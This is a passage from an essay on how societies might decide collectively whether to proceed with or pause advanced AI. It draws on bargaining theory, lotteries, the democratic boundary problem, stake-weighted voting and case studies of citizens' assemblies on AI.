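| Leave both open | 18 | 9 |
| Toss a coin between giraffes and canaries | 15 | 7.5 |

A proportional split is the worst choice here. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore use a lottery instead of dividing the bricks. Each representative's chance of deciding equals the credence in their theory, and the representatives can make binding contracts before the draw. Both would rather leave the shafts open than toss a coin, so they agree to do that and never need the draw. The staged plan is the equivalent compromise for the advisers.

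Sometimes there is no such compromise. Greaves notes in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty* that when there are only two options, the Nash solution always returns the disagreement point. Whoever sets that point therefore determines the result of the bargaining. If the advisers can only proceed or pause, and the disagreement point is a lottery with a 60% chance of proceeding, the result is that same lottery. If the disagreement point is instead that companies continue to build, that is the result.

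Kaczmarek and colleagues consider two ways to decide when the representatives can't agree. One is to hold the lottery. In their version of the trolley problem, someone with 10% credence that they ought to kill one man to save two strangers would kill him with 10% probability. One of the three authors finds this plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". The other way is to choose the option most likely to win the lottery, which would spare the man. Under this rule the advisers would proceed, and the 40% who wanted to pause would have influence only while a deal was still possible. Newberry and Ord's difficulty with real people would also return, because people have no reason to fear a lottery they know will never take place.

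One argument for holding a real lottery over proceeding and pausing is that it's fair, since each person's view gets an equal chance and the minority isn't certain to lose. But a lottery can't be safer than both options, because its risk lies between theirs whatever value of *p* the group adopts. The adviser at 20% would accept a 16% risk when a pause carries only 10%. People may accept a lottery for a scarce kidney because somebody has to go without. When the lottery is over whether to expose everyone to a danger, the only scarce thing it shares out is the power to decide.

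The lottery also favours irreversible options if the group repeats it. The group can end a pause next year, but it may be impossible to undo building a superintelligence. If the advisers held a new draw every year with the same 60% chance of proceeding, the chance of still pausing after five draws would be about 1%. Even a faction with 5% of the votes would be more likely than not to get its superintelligence within 14 years. For the original odds to hold, the group would have to hold one draw and respect a pause for a fixed period.

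### Trading a slower pace for wider access

Bargaining is more promising when it covers several issues. Suppose a cautious camp values a slow pace at 10 and, because it worries a little about misuse, narrow access to medical and educational AI at 2. A benefits camp values wide access, including in poor countries, at 10 and a fast pace at 2.

| Policy | Cautious camp | Benefits camp |
|---|---|---|
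| Fast pace, narrow access | 2 | 2 |
| Fast pace, wide access | 0 | 12 |
| Slow pace, narrow access | 12 | 0 |
| Slow pace, wide access | 10 | 10 |

If the camps have equal weight and settle each issue by a separate coin toss, each expects a value of 6. They also run a one-in-four risk of a fast pace with narrow access, which neither camp likes much. If they decide both issues together, the Nash bargaining solution is a slow pace with wide access, worth 10 to each.

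The bargain therefore depends on how one groups the decisions, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the problem of small worlds. In their example, a woman must decide whether to kill one person to save two, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. The bargain changes when she considers the two choices together. Considering every decision of her life at once would avoid the problem, but nobody could do it, and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the right grouping is whatever plans she can decide on now. That answer works well for one person, but less well for a society in which a company sets the pace and a health ministry controls access.

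Newberry and Ord's parliament has a related problem when it votes on two options at a time. Suppose three equal blocs rank the AI policies as follows.

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc 1 | Proceed | Slow down | Pause |
| Bloc 2 | Slow down | Pause | Proceed |
| Bloc 3 | Pause | Proceed | Slow down |

The third bloc thinks that slowing down delays the benefits without making AI much safer. Two-thirds of the delegates prefer proceeding to slowing down, two-thirds prefer slowing down to pausing, and two-thirds prefer pausing to proceeding. If the parliament first votes between two policies and then puts the winner against the remaining one, the policy that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result.

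Whether the camps trade also depends on what policy they would get without a deal. If the current policy is a fast pace with narrow access, both camps gain 8 from the deal. If it is a fast pace with wide access, the benefits camp already has 12, and the cautious camp has nothing to offer that would make a slower pace worthwhile. Real negotiators can also make threats or misstate what they want, which Newberry and Ord can rule out by assumption.

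Some people would object that the cautious camp shouldn't have to make concessions on access in exchange for a slower pace, because nobody may expose others to a serious risk of death without their consent. On that view, the disagreement point should be that nobody builds, and those who want to build should have to offer something in return. Someone who thinks companies are free to build until a government can justify stopping them would start from the opposite point. We can use bargaining theory to calculate a deal from either starting point, but not to decide which one is fair.

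### Dividing a worldview to gain seats

If influence depends on how many worldviews take part, people have a reason to divide theirs. Suppose an organiser gives every worldview the same number of seats, and begins with one that favours proceeding and one that favours pausing. The pause side could split into three worldviews, based on loss of control, terrorism and concentration of power, and claim three-quarters of the seats. The other side could respond with separate worldviews for medicine, economic growth and national security.

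Allocating seats in proportion to credence or headcount avoids this, because when a worldview splits, its parts divide the same seats. In Newberry and Ord's parliament, delegates vote as individuals, so it doesn't matter whether 90 utilitarians form one party or ten. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula has the same advantage. If a worldview with a weight of 0.3 splits into otherwise identical parts with weights of 0.2 and 0.1, its contribution to the product stays the same, because *x*^0.2 × *x*^0.1 = *x*^0.3.

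Kaczmarek and colleagues use an unweighted version of the Nash solution, since their representatives' credences already determine how much money each one starts with. This allows a smaller advantage from splitting, which restoring the weights would remove. Suppose two worldviews could gain $30 million together by cooperating, and utility is linear in money. The unweighted formula gives each a gain of $15 million. If one of them splits into two identical worldviews that share its money and aims, its gain appears twice in the product, so the pair gains $20 million and the other worldview gains $10 million.

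Under plurality voting, a majority can also lose by splitting its votes. If 60 delegates want to proceed but divide evenly between two ways of proceeding, each option gets 30 votes and loses to pausing, which gets 40. A real lottery would still give the two ways of proceeding a combined chance of 60%.

### No common scale

Bargaining doesn't require anyone to compare one worldview's utility with another's. If a bloc multiplies all its values by ten, the product for every possible deal rises by the same factor, so the best deal stays the same. This is an advantage over adding up values, which would let bloc B in the race example change the result by exaggerating its gains and losses. Bargaining also prevents a worldview with astronomical stakes from dominating the decision.

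However, the formula can't account for one side having much more to lose. Greaves describes a person with 90% credence that eating meat is permissible and slightly preferable, and 10% credence that it is seriously wrong. If this person maximized expected moral value, they would probably refrain. Under the Nash solution, with a lottery as the disagreement point, they would eat meat with 90% probability, however serious the possible wrong. Likewise, in a choice between proceeding and pausing, someone who would find a delay mildly annoying counts as much as someone who expects proceeding to kill them.

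Stakes can still matter when a bargain covers several issues, because people can make concessions on the issues they care about less. But the bargaining formula compares each person's concerns only with that person's other concerns. The cautious camp can get a slow pace by making concessions on access, but a person who cares only about survival has nothing to concede.

One could create a common scale by stretching or shrinking each worldview's values until they all cover the same range, but the result depends on which options are included. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker with four applications to assess who is unsure whether to count all sentient animals or only humans.

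| Application | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that harms many rats | −50 | 0 |

Nobody would choose the migraine research, since every other application is at least as good on both views. But if the grant-maker gives the views equal credence and rescales each one's values to run from 0 to 1, adding the migraine research to the list changes the option with the highest total from disease eradication to cash. This happens because the −50 shrinks the differences between the other options on the view that counts all animals. The Nash solution changes in the same way if the disagreement point is each view's worst result on the full list. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest leaving out options that are worse than another on some view and better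 on none, and note that the same fix works for expected moral value.

The 2019 draft of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximising expected moral value. The version published in 2024 found it neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior. One doubt about bargaining raised in the paper is especially relevant to AI. With linear utilities, the Nash solution treats dividing a donation in half as no better than tossing a coin for all of it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to divide their donations would be just as happy with the coin toss. When the choice is whether to build superintelligence, dividing may be impossible, which would leave only the coin toss.

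## Who has a claim to take part

Every procedure so far has started from a list of participants, such as five advisers or three blocs. Whoever draws up that list can settle the outcome before anyone votes. In a hypothetical example, the countries that build advanced AI have a fifth of the world's population, and 60% of their people want to proceed. Everywhere else, 60% want to pause. A vote in the AI-building countries alone would favour proceeding, while a worldwide vote would favour pausing by 56% to 44%.

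### The boundary problem

Democracy is a way for a group to make decisions, so there has to be a group first. A vote on who belongs to the group would need its own electorate, choosing that electorate would take another vote, and so on without end. This is the boundary problem. The political scientist Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that the great philosophers of democracy had almost totally neglected it, and F. G. Whelan concluded in 1983 that democratic theory can't solve it. Tännsjö quotes both in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*.

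Whelan's argument shows that a vote cannot choose the first electorate, but some electorates may still be better than others. Tännsjö, following the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, replies that a theory can set a standard for who ought to belong, and that people can then judge an existing electorate by that standard, however it came about. An all-male electorate that votes to admit women has improved itself, even though women had no part in the vote. Tännsjö also suggests having 15 randomly picked people choose the founders who would write the rules, but somebody would still have to decide whose names go into the draw.

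### Everyone affected, and everyone who might be

The most popular standard is the all-affected principle, under which anyone whose interests are affected by a decision has a claim to a say in it. *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice* (Warren, 2017) connects it with a maxim of Roman law, that what touches all must be approved by all. Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle anyone would find. He also recalled a friend in Latin America who said, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections.

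The philosopher Robert Goodin found a flaw in the usual reading of the all-affected principle. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) illustrates it with an example. Suppose a government can pay for either a data centre in the north or a hospital in the south. If it builds the data centre, only northerners' lives change, so only they were entitled to vote. If it builds the hospital, only southerners were entitled to vote. Nobody can tell who should vote until the decision has been made, and southerners plainly have an interest in the hospital even if it isn't built.

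Goodin therefore gives a say to everyone whom any option could affect. But the government could also have spent the money on vaccines in Malawi or a school in Peru, so this group has no obvious limit. Goodin accepts that his principle would give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He admits that this is impractical and treats it as an ideal for real institutions to approximate.

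Lagerspetz replies that people wanted the principle in order to draw boundaries, but it implies that ideally there would be none. It also doesn't identify the second-best electorate. If the whole world can't vote on something, a nation isn't necessarily a better substitute than a town. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, proposes a middle course, which includes everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and capacity to take. However, people disagree about which consequences of advanced AI are foreseeable, and the adviser whose estimate is 0.1% might say that a catastrophe is not one of them.

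Goodin considers it harmless to include too many people, because those with nothing at stake would vote at random and cancel one another out. Lagerspetz objects that such people often vote from prejudice or a wish to interfere. Even random votes wouldn't reliably cancel out. If 1,000 affected people all vote the same way and a million others vote at random, the affected people will lose about one time in six.

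### People who exist under only one option

Extinction risk seems to make this question easy. An event that kills everyone affects all eight billion living people on any reading of the principle, so they all have a claim. Distance doesn't weaken it, since someone in Lagos is no safer from a hostile superintelligence in California than someone in San Francisco. Goodin argues in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (in Fung and Gray, 2024) that living near one another mattered only because neighbours used to have the most frequent, certain, deep and wide-ranging dealings.

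People who haven't been born are the difficult case. Tännsjö calls future people "necessary" if they will exist whatever we decide. Other future people will exist only because of what we decide, and merely possible people would have existed if we had decided differently. A big political decision soon changes who meets whom and when they have children. Tännsjö quotes Derek Parfit's estimate that after three centuries a community would contain nobody who would have been born whichever policy was chosen.

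Tännsjö concludes that we don't affect distant generations in the ordinary sense. Someone born in 2300 because governments paused AI can't complain that the pause made her worse off, since she wouldn't exist without it. If humanity dies out, the people who would have followed never exist, so they aren't made worse off either. The all-affected principle therefore doesn't require anyone to include distant generations in the decision. Tännsjö still thinks the future matters a great deal, but he wants living voters to treat it as a moral question and look for the right answer instead of adding up interests.

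So on this view the loss of all later generations, which many people consider the worst part of extinction, gives nobody a claim to a vote. The argument is much weaker for the near future. A child due next month will almost certainly be born whether or not governments sign a treaty this week, so their decision can harm that child in the ordinary sense.

Counting possible people creates a different problem. If representatives cast one vote for each of the 10^16 possible future people in Bostrom's earlier work, they would outvote the living by more than a million to one. Tännsjö imagines a choice between ten billion very happy people and eleven billion different people whose lives are barely worth living. With one vote each, the eleven billion win. Giving people votes in proportion to what they stand to gain from existing reverses this result, but a large enough group with lives barely worth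 living would still win. If a very happy life is worth 100 times as much as one barely worth living, that group would need a little over a trillion people to outvote the ten billion.

According to the preface of Bowman (2022), *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem*, Arrhenius finds that some versions of the all-affected principle lead to total utilitarianism if "guardian angels" vote on behalf of future people. Anyone who rejects total utilitarianism therefore has a reason to reject that electorate too, so people who disagree about that theory can't agree on who votes and leave population ethics for later.

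### Who can speak for the unborn

Several philosophers have proposed reserving seats in parliaments for representatives of future generations. Tännsjö objects that future people, unlike voters, can't hold a representative to account. Lagerspetz argues that people take part through a representative only if they can authorise that representative. Appointing somebody to speak for the unborn might lead to better decisions, but it wouldn't fulfil any right they have to take part.

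In 1983, Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren defended appointing representatives for future people, comparing them to trustees who manage an estate for descendants not yet born. Future people can't authorise their representatives, just as babies can't authorise their guardians. But a court can remove a bad guardian because people broadly agree on what is good for a baby. With AI, one representative could sincerely demand a pause for the sake of future people and another could demand advanced AI for the same reason, so whoever appoints the representative would in effect be choosing an estimate of *p*.

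In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey would use trustees for people who can't judge their own interests, but they wouldn't give parents extra votes on the main political issues. Instead, they would have the whole electorate represent children and future generations. They think designing institutions on the assumption that voters don't care about posterity would be insulting, and that the assumption might be self-fulfilling. Their approach avoids a dispute over who gets special seats, but it leaves future people dependent on the goodwill of the living. A proxy who may speak and demand answers but not vote would be a reasonable compromise, since it matters less that future people haven't authorised the proxy if the proxy has no power to decide.

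### AI systems as members

Bowman's collection also includes a paper by Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg on whether AI systems could belong to an electorate. They find that neither of the main principles of inclusion rules this out. To qualify, a system would have to be able to act as an agent and have interests of its own that a decision could harm. It is uncertain whether any system will ever meet both conditions.

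Systems that did qualify would raise the same problem as future people, since many would exist only if developers proceeded. Copying would raise a new problem, because a company that can run a million copies of a system could quickly create a million voters. Counting all the copies as one voter would prevent this, but would be unfair if each copy had separate interests.

### People whom the law binds

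The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to everyone who is subject to a government's laws. Lagerspetz traces its influence to campaigns for the vote. During the French Revolution, Olympe de Gouges argued that if women could be sent to the scaffold, they should be able to sit in the assembly. The principle fits existing electorates fairly well, and a government can usually tell in advance whom its laws bind. However, people can be bound by a law without feeling its effects. Lagerspetz says that, as a middle-aged academic with little property, he can neither obey nor disobey many of Finland's laws.

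This difference matters when a few states host the developers. American law binds American companies, so on this principle US residents, about 4% of humanity, have a claim to decide what those companies may build. The rest of humanity has no such claim, although it shares the danger.

Goodin points out that states claim the right to prosecute foreigners who counterfeit their currency or plan terrorism against them from abroad, so the all-subjected principle would also give many foreigners a vote. The principle has an odd result for AI. If the United States made it a crime to train a dangerous system anywhere in the world, foreigners could claim a vote on the ban because they would be subject to it. But they could claim no vote on a decision merely to let American companies train such a system, even though that decision might kill them.

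Someone who thinks coercion is what needs justifying could accept this. It resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the burden of proof lies on those who want to restrict AI. But a person killed by someone else's superintelligence loses far more freedom than a person forbidden to build one. For this decision, the all-affected principle is the better guide to who has a claim, at least among the living.

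### Votes in proportion to stakes

Some people may have a larger claim to take part than others. Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that power should be proportional to stakes, meaning how much the choice between the options affects a person's interests. By interests they mean human flourishing, not only money. On this view, equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, as in most national elections. When stakes are very unequal, they argue, giving everyone an equal vote shows less respect, because people with little to lose can overrule those with a lot to lose.

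They also prove that stake-weighted votes avoid circular majorities like the one in the previous section, where three blocs voted and every policy lost to another. Suppose those blocs value the policies as follows.

| | Proceed | Slow down | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bloc 2 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Bloc 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 7 | 15 | 12 |

In a stake-weighted vote, a bloc's weight is the difference between the values it assigns to the two policies on the ballot. Bloc 2 has 10 votes on proceeding versus slowing down, while the other blocs have one each, so slowing down wins by 10 to 2. Slowing down also beats pausing by 5 to 2, and pausing beats proceeding by 7 to 2. These votes always rank the policies by their total value across blocs, because the winner's margin equals the difference between the two policies' totals. The weights must be set separately for each pair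 of policies, since a bloc may care a lot about one choice and hardly at all about another.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that there is still reason to vote once the stakes are known, because one can often tell how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option they prefer. They wouldn't give experts extra votes, because technical knowledge doesn't entitle anyone to represent other people's interests. They think experts should influence the decision by persuading voters in the debate.

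In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) also want votes proportional to stakes, but they object to how Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey rely on a theory of social justice and allow extra weight for the worse off. If they used the square root of well-being, for example, a rise from 1 to 4 would count as much as a rise from 100 to 121. Angell and Huseby argue that people disagree about justice and should settle that disagreement by voting, so a theory of justice shouldn't set the weights beforehand. They add that poor voters might use their extra votes to elect someone who makes them poorer.

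These are good objections. Another of their objections is that two equally well-off people would get equal votes even if the decision affected one enormously and the other barely. This one is less convincing, because Brighouse and Fleurbaey's formula uses the change between options and so would give the person barely affected very little weight.

A more basic objection is that unequal votes deny people equal standing. Goodin and Ana Tanasoca propose giving everyone the same total voting power to divide among all the decisions that affect them. Someone who used half of it on AI would have half left for everything else. Angell and Huseby reply that this equalises a resource for its own sake, when the purpose of a vote is to give people control over their lives. Someone affected by many decisions would have less say in each.

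That answers Goodin and Tanasoca's proposal better than it answers the worry behind it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey themselves refuse to rank ordinary adults by moral competence, partly because being publicly ranked low would hurt people. Being officially told that your survival entitles you to a fifth of a vote could hurt just as much.

### Sixty years or twelve

Years of life left might seem a fair measure of the stakes in a decision about extinction. A person who can expect 60 more years would have five times the vote of one who can expect 12. (Axel Gosseries examines the case for giving older citizens less weight in Bowman's collection, and concludes that it faces serious and perhaps insurmountable objections.)

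But the older person may have more to gain from AI medicine. Suppose a catastrophe would kill both people at once, and that otherwise advanced AI would add 20 years to each life. Pausing brings no new medicine and leaves the usual 10% risk. The younger person can expect 0.9 × 60 = 54 years from pausing and (1 − *p*) × 80 from proceeding. The older person can expect 10.8 years from pausing and (1 − *p*) × 32 from proceeding. Each person's stake is the difference between their two figures.

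| Estimate of *p* | Younger person's change from proceeding | Older person's change from proceeding | Younger person's votes for each vote of the older |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +25.9 years | +21.2 years | 1.2 |
| 1% | +25.2 years | +20.9 years | 1.2 |
| 5% | +22.0 years | +19.6 years | 1.1 |
| 20% | +10.0 years | +14.8 years | 0.7 |
| 90% | −46.0 years | −7.6 years | 6.1 |

The older person should have the larger vote if the adviser at 20% is right, but the younger one should have about six times as much as her if the adviser at 90% is right. The group wanted a vote because it couldn't agree on *p*, but it needs *p* to allocate the votes. Pooling the estimates doesn't solve this, because the allocation then depends on the pooling method. With the mean of 23.2%, the older person has almost twice the younger one's vote, and with the geometric pool of 6.1% she has slightly less than the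 younger one.

If the group let people use their own estimates, a younger person who believed the 90% estimate would have 4.6 times the vote of one who believed the 20% estimate, only because they were more alarmed. Brighouse and Fleurbaey defend stake-weighted votes on the assumption that people roughly know the size of the stakes and disagree about what to do. With advanced AI, people disagree about the size too. Equal votes are easier to defend here than in most cases of unequal stakes, because no one can measure the inequality in a way that the losers would have reason to accept.

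### Is the study of existential risk representative?

People who study catastrophic risks now have much more influence over this debate than they would if all eight billion people had an equal vote. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that their field is unrepresentative of humanity. They trace its founding ideas to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines total utilitarianism, transhumanism and strong longtermism. Transhumanism values moving beyond human biology, and strong longtermism holds that effects on the far future should sometimes decide what we do now.

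These beliefs shaped the field's definitions. In Bostrom's early work, a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" counts as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that a billion years of sustainable and fairly shared life without major technical progress would then belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, and they doubt that many people would agree. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% were men. The field's main centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of its money comes from billionaires.

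Cremer and Kemp argue that the field's scholars deliberately seek influence, even if they don't make decisions themselves, and that their ideas have already reached a report by the UN Secretary-General. They also think the field's values affect its advice. By their account, Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* names AI as the largest existential risk of the next century, yet recommends research on making AI safe instead of delaying or stopping its development.

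A stronger reply is that people can worry about AI without holding these values, because the deaths of eight billion people would be bad enough. Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would want to avoid extinction. Values closer to common sense don't always favour caution, either. Bostrom's calculation for people now alive, for example, supports proceeding at a far higher risk than most longtermists would accept. The charge is therefore more damaging to the field's definitions and policy advice than to its warnings.

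Cremer and Kemp also expect a wider range of people to make better judgements, citing work by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which diverse groups solve problems more accurately than less diverse ones. The 2022 tournament only partly supports this, since combining many forecasts helped but the educated public did badly. Specialists therefore remain the better source for *p*. Cremer and Kemp also propose separating the study of extinction risks from the ethics of extinction, which would help keep specialists' estimates apart from judgements about which risks are worth taking.

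Cremer and Kemp expect democracies to restrain extreme policies because voters won't accept a global catastrophe that could kill them. Voters' self-interest protects the living better than the unborn, and voters can't rely on it to choose between proceeding with AI and pausing when both could kill them. Cremer and Kemp want existential risk researchers to submit their policy recommendations to deliberative assemblies, whose members could be chosen by lot, and to wait for ordinary citizens to approve them. An assembly of Britons would represent Britain better than researchers in Oxford and Cambridge do, but people in Lagos would still have no say.

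## Citizens' assemblies and other deliberative panels

A citizens' assembly is a group of randomly selected people who learn about a public question, discuss it for several days and recommend what to do. The whole world can't take a week off to study AI before a vote, but a few dozen people can if organisers pay them for their time. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 1,000 assemblies and similar panels so far. According to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), cities such as Paris, Brussels and Copenhagen have made them a permanent part of government. The same paper proposes panels that would decide on a population's behalf whether to consent to the use of its data. Such a panel is one way to seek the "collective consent" that Häggström wants for AI.

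### From the question to the reply

Organisers begin by deciding what to ask. A 40-person assembly for French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends in November 2025 considering AI in general. A narrower question is more likely to get an answer that a government can use. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes a hypothetical British assembly whose 100 members spend 60 hours considering how the country should address the risks of AI persuasion.

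Panels usually have between 30 and 200 members. Organisers choose them by stratified random selection, a lottery adjusted so that the panel resembles the population in characteristics such as age, sex and education. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how this worked in Switzerland. The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses, and 734 people filled in a questionnaire. Of these, 177 were willing and able to attend all four days. The organisers drew 40 of them, varying the volunteers' chances of selection to correct imbalances.

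| | 734 respondents | 177 volunteers | 40 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Politically furthest right (8–10 on a scale of 0–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

A lottery can correct only for the traits that organisers include. The Swiss organisers balanced their panel by age, sex, education and political position, but not by opinions about AI, although their questionnaire asked about them. Suppose 30% of a population is worried about AI, and worried people are twice as likely as others to volunteer. They would make up 46% of the volunteers, and a draw balanced only by age and education may not reduce that share.

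A group this small can also misrepresent the public by chance. In the earlier example of a world that favours a pause by 56% to 44%, a perfectly random panel of 40 would have a majority for proceeding about 18% of the time. With 200 members, this would happen about 4% of the time. A narrow vote in a small panel is therefore weak evidence of what the public wants.

After selection, the members learn about the subject. On the first day in Switzerland, Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, explained how AI works, and two members of the national parliament discussed regulation and data security. The members questioned more experts on the second day. They then worked in small groups to identify the issues that mattered most to them and, after discussion, merged eight clusters of issues into five. Five groups each drafted proposals on one issue. The whole assembly debated the drafts,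 voted where it had to choose between them, and watched on a large screen as the organisers edited the wording.

The 20 proposals include a federal office for AI, a levy on providers that cause lasting job losses, and a label for works made by humans. None of them is about a catastrophe, although 63% of the people surveyed were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. In their preamble, the members did ask for limits on what AI systems may decide on their own. They may have left catastrophe out because they were writing for Swiss authorities, who can't stop a company in California.

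Finally, somebody with power has to reply to the panel. In the British sketch, the government promises beforehand to respond publicly to the main recommendations. It could still reject them, but people would expect it to explain why, and the losing side needs those reasons if it is to accept the decision. The Swiss organisers had no such promise from an authority. They describe the proposals as a working basis for future debate and report no decision that changed as a result.

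### Panels in America and for two AI companies

The United States held its first national assembly on AI in October 2023, according to Brookings. Zhang, the political scientist who led it, writes in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (2024) that 40 randomly selected residents of 21 states met by video for eight days and heard from eight experts. Before the event, Zhang said in an interview for AI2050's *Community Perspective* that participants would get a stipend, laptops and help with childcare. Without such support, a panel easily fills up with people who have money and free time.

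The assembly discussed "high-risk AI", which meant health care, face recognition, internet search and administrative data, not catastrophic risk. Most members wanted courts and government agencies, not developers, to decide who is accountable when an AI system causes harm. They also agreed that a system that violates people's civil rights does serious harm even when it is "technically correct". Zhang planned to publish the recommendations and present them in Washington, but she does not report that they changed any decision.

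Meta's community forum with Stanford University was closer to a deliberative poll, which measures how discussion changes people's individual opinions. In October 2024, about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey considered 19 proposals on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user). According to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, about 1,000 others answered the surveys without deliberating, so the researchers could separate the effect of the discussion from changes that would have happened anyway.

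Participants wanted agents to remember their past behaviour only if users opted in, and they disliked agents completing tasks without telling them. These preferences concern how a product should treat its users, and the forum did not address catastrophic risk. Stanford CDDRL does not report that Meta changed any decision as a result.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes an exercise involving OpenAI in which 1,000 Americans ranked statements about making AI safe by repeatedly choosing between two of them. The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements, and participants added the other 44, including all of the top five. The highest-ranked statement was a concern about relying too much on something people don't understand. Ten statements were about "advanced AI", including systems that take over, and this category ranked sixth out of 15.

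The exercise therefore touched on catastrophic risk, but participants couldn't vote against AI as such, because the organisers removed statements they could not act on, such as one that humanity shouldn't be dabbling in AI at all. This made sense for an exercise designed to produce tests for language models, but the results can't show how many people would have preferred to stop developing AI. OpenAI had promised to consider the findings and respond to them, and it met six of the participants. It agreed that over-reliance needed more thorough evaluation and listed work already under way, but named no decision it had changed.

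### Values for citizens, probabilities for experts

An assembly on catastrophic risk would need a task that its members can do well, such as judging how bad the outcomes would be and how much risk is tolerable. Forty people picked by lot are unlikely to become good judges of *p* in four days, given how badly the educated public did in the 2022 tournament. An assembly also couldn't diagnose a technical failure overnight.

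This suggests dividing the work between citizens and experts to keep questions of value separate from questions of fact. An assembly would set a ceiling on the risk and decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency. Experts would estimate whether a project stays below the ceiling. A later assembly would review whether companies and officials had kept to the limits. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate did something similar to the first task when it turned a long-term emissions target into policy proposals while considering who should bear the burden.

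The members have to hear from experts, and the organisers have to choose which ones. Suppose they call three of the five advisers as witnesses. If the members take the mean of the three estimates, *p* is above 10% for the six possible trios that include the adviser at 90%, and below 10% for the other four. If they take the median, *p* is above 10% for only three trios. The organisers could therefore settle the policy by their choice of witnesses, before the assembly meets and without misleading anyone.

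Leaving *p* to a separate group of experts would only partly solve this, because witnesses also describe what a catastrophe would be like, whether survivors could rebuild, and what AI medicine might achieve. Someone who has just heard a doctor describe the diseases AI could cure may accept a higher risk than someone who has just heard a biologist describe an engineered pandemic.

At the Swiss assembly, for example, the main expert worked for the centre that organised it. By the end, the members viewed AI more favourably than before, and one of their proposals was lasting public funding for AI research at institutions such as EPFL. They may have learned that some of their fears were exaggerated, and a university is a reasonable place to spend research money. The members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but that is weak evidence that the selection of witnesses was balanced, because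 people can't easily notice the absence of a witness they have never heard of.

Organisers could show members the full spread of expert estimates before any witness speaks, and let those who favour proceeding and those who favour pausing each nominate half the witnesses. A better check would be to run two assemblies with different witnesses and compare the highest risk each would accept. If one accepted a 10% risk and the other only 1%, the choice of witnesses might have mattered more than the public's values, although two small panels could also differ by chance.

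A panel that reviews conduct afterwards can examine a near miss or a broken promise, but it can't hold anyone to account for a catastrophe that nobody survived. It would also need a company's internal records, some of which could help attackers if they became public. Citizens might so have to rely on experts with security clearance to tell them what the records contain, which would bring back the problem of choosing witnesses.

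### Agreement and extremes

Discussion can bring people's views closer together or make them more extreme. If people who favour a pause in AI development talk mainly to one another, they will hear new arguments for it and few against, and may end up more certain than any of them was at the start. Organisers use random selection and balanced briefings partly to prevent this.

Research on assemblies is mostly encouraging. *From Clicks to Consensus* cites findings that panels typically reach high rates of agreement, can overcome polarisation and are not easily manipulated by how elites frame an issue. Chwalisz and colleagues also conclude that assemblies can reduce polarisation. They cite research covering decades of practice, but they are not neutral, because they write for DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes assemblies.

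Members reach high agreement more easily when they write the proposals themselves. The Swiss members could soften or drop anything divisive, and few people object to proposals such as teaching children about online scams. An assembly that had to choose between proceeding with advanced AI and pausing could not soften or drop the divisive options, unless it was free to suggest something like the staged plan.

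Meta's forum provides better evidence of how discussion changes opinions, because it had a control group. In several countries, participants became much more positive about the benefits of AI. After the discussion, more of them believed that AI agents help people to be creative, but fewer believed that AI would make people less lonely. These shifts in the average don't show whether participants moved to extremes, because everyone's opinion can move in the same direction while the gaps between people narrow, widen or stay the same.

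The favourable shift might not carry over to catastrophic risk. The participants had spent their time on useful products, and an assembly that spent four days on loss of control could easily become less favourable. Small groups can also diverge, as the two in the malware workshop did. Organisers could reshuffle the groups every day so that the same few people don't keep reinforcing one another's views.

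Agreement means less when participants volunteer than when they are selected at random. From late October 2025, members of Project Save the World held five weekly discussions of AI risk. Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the final session as a good example of how citizens' assemblies work, but the participants had signed up for it. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026) lists the policies they adopted by consensus, starting with limits on the water and energy that data centres use. A random group might have chosen different priorities or failed to reach a consensus.

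### A global assembly

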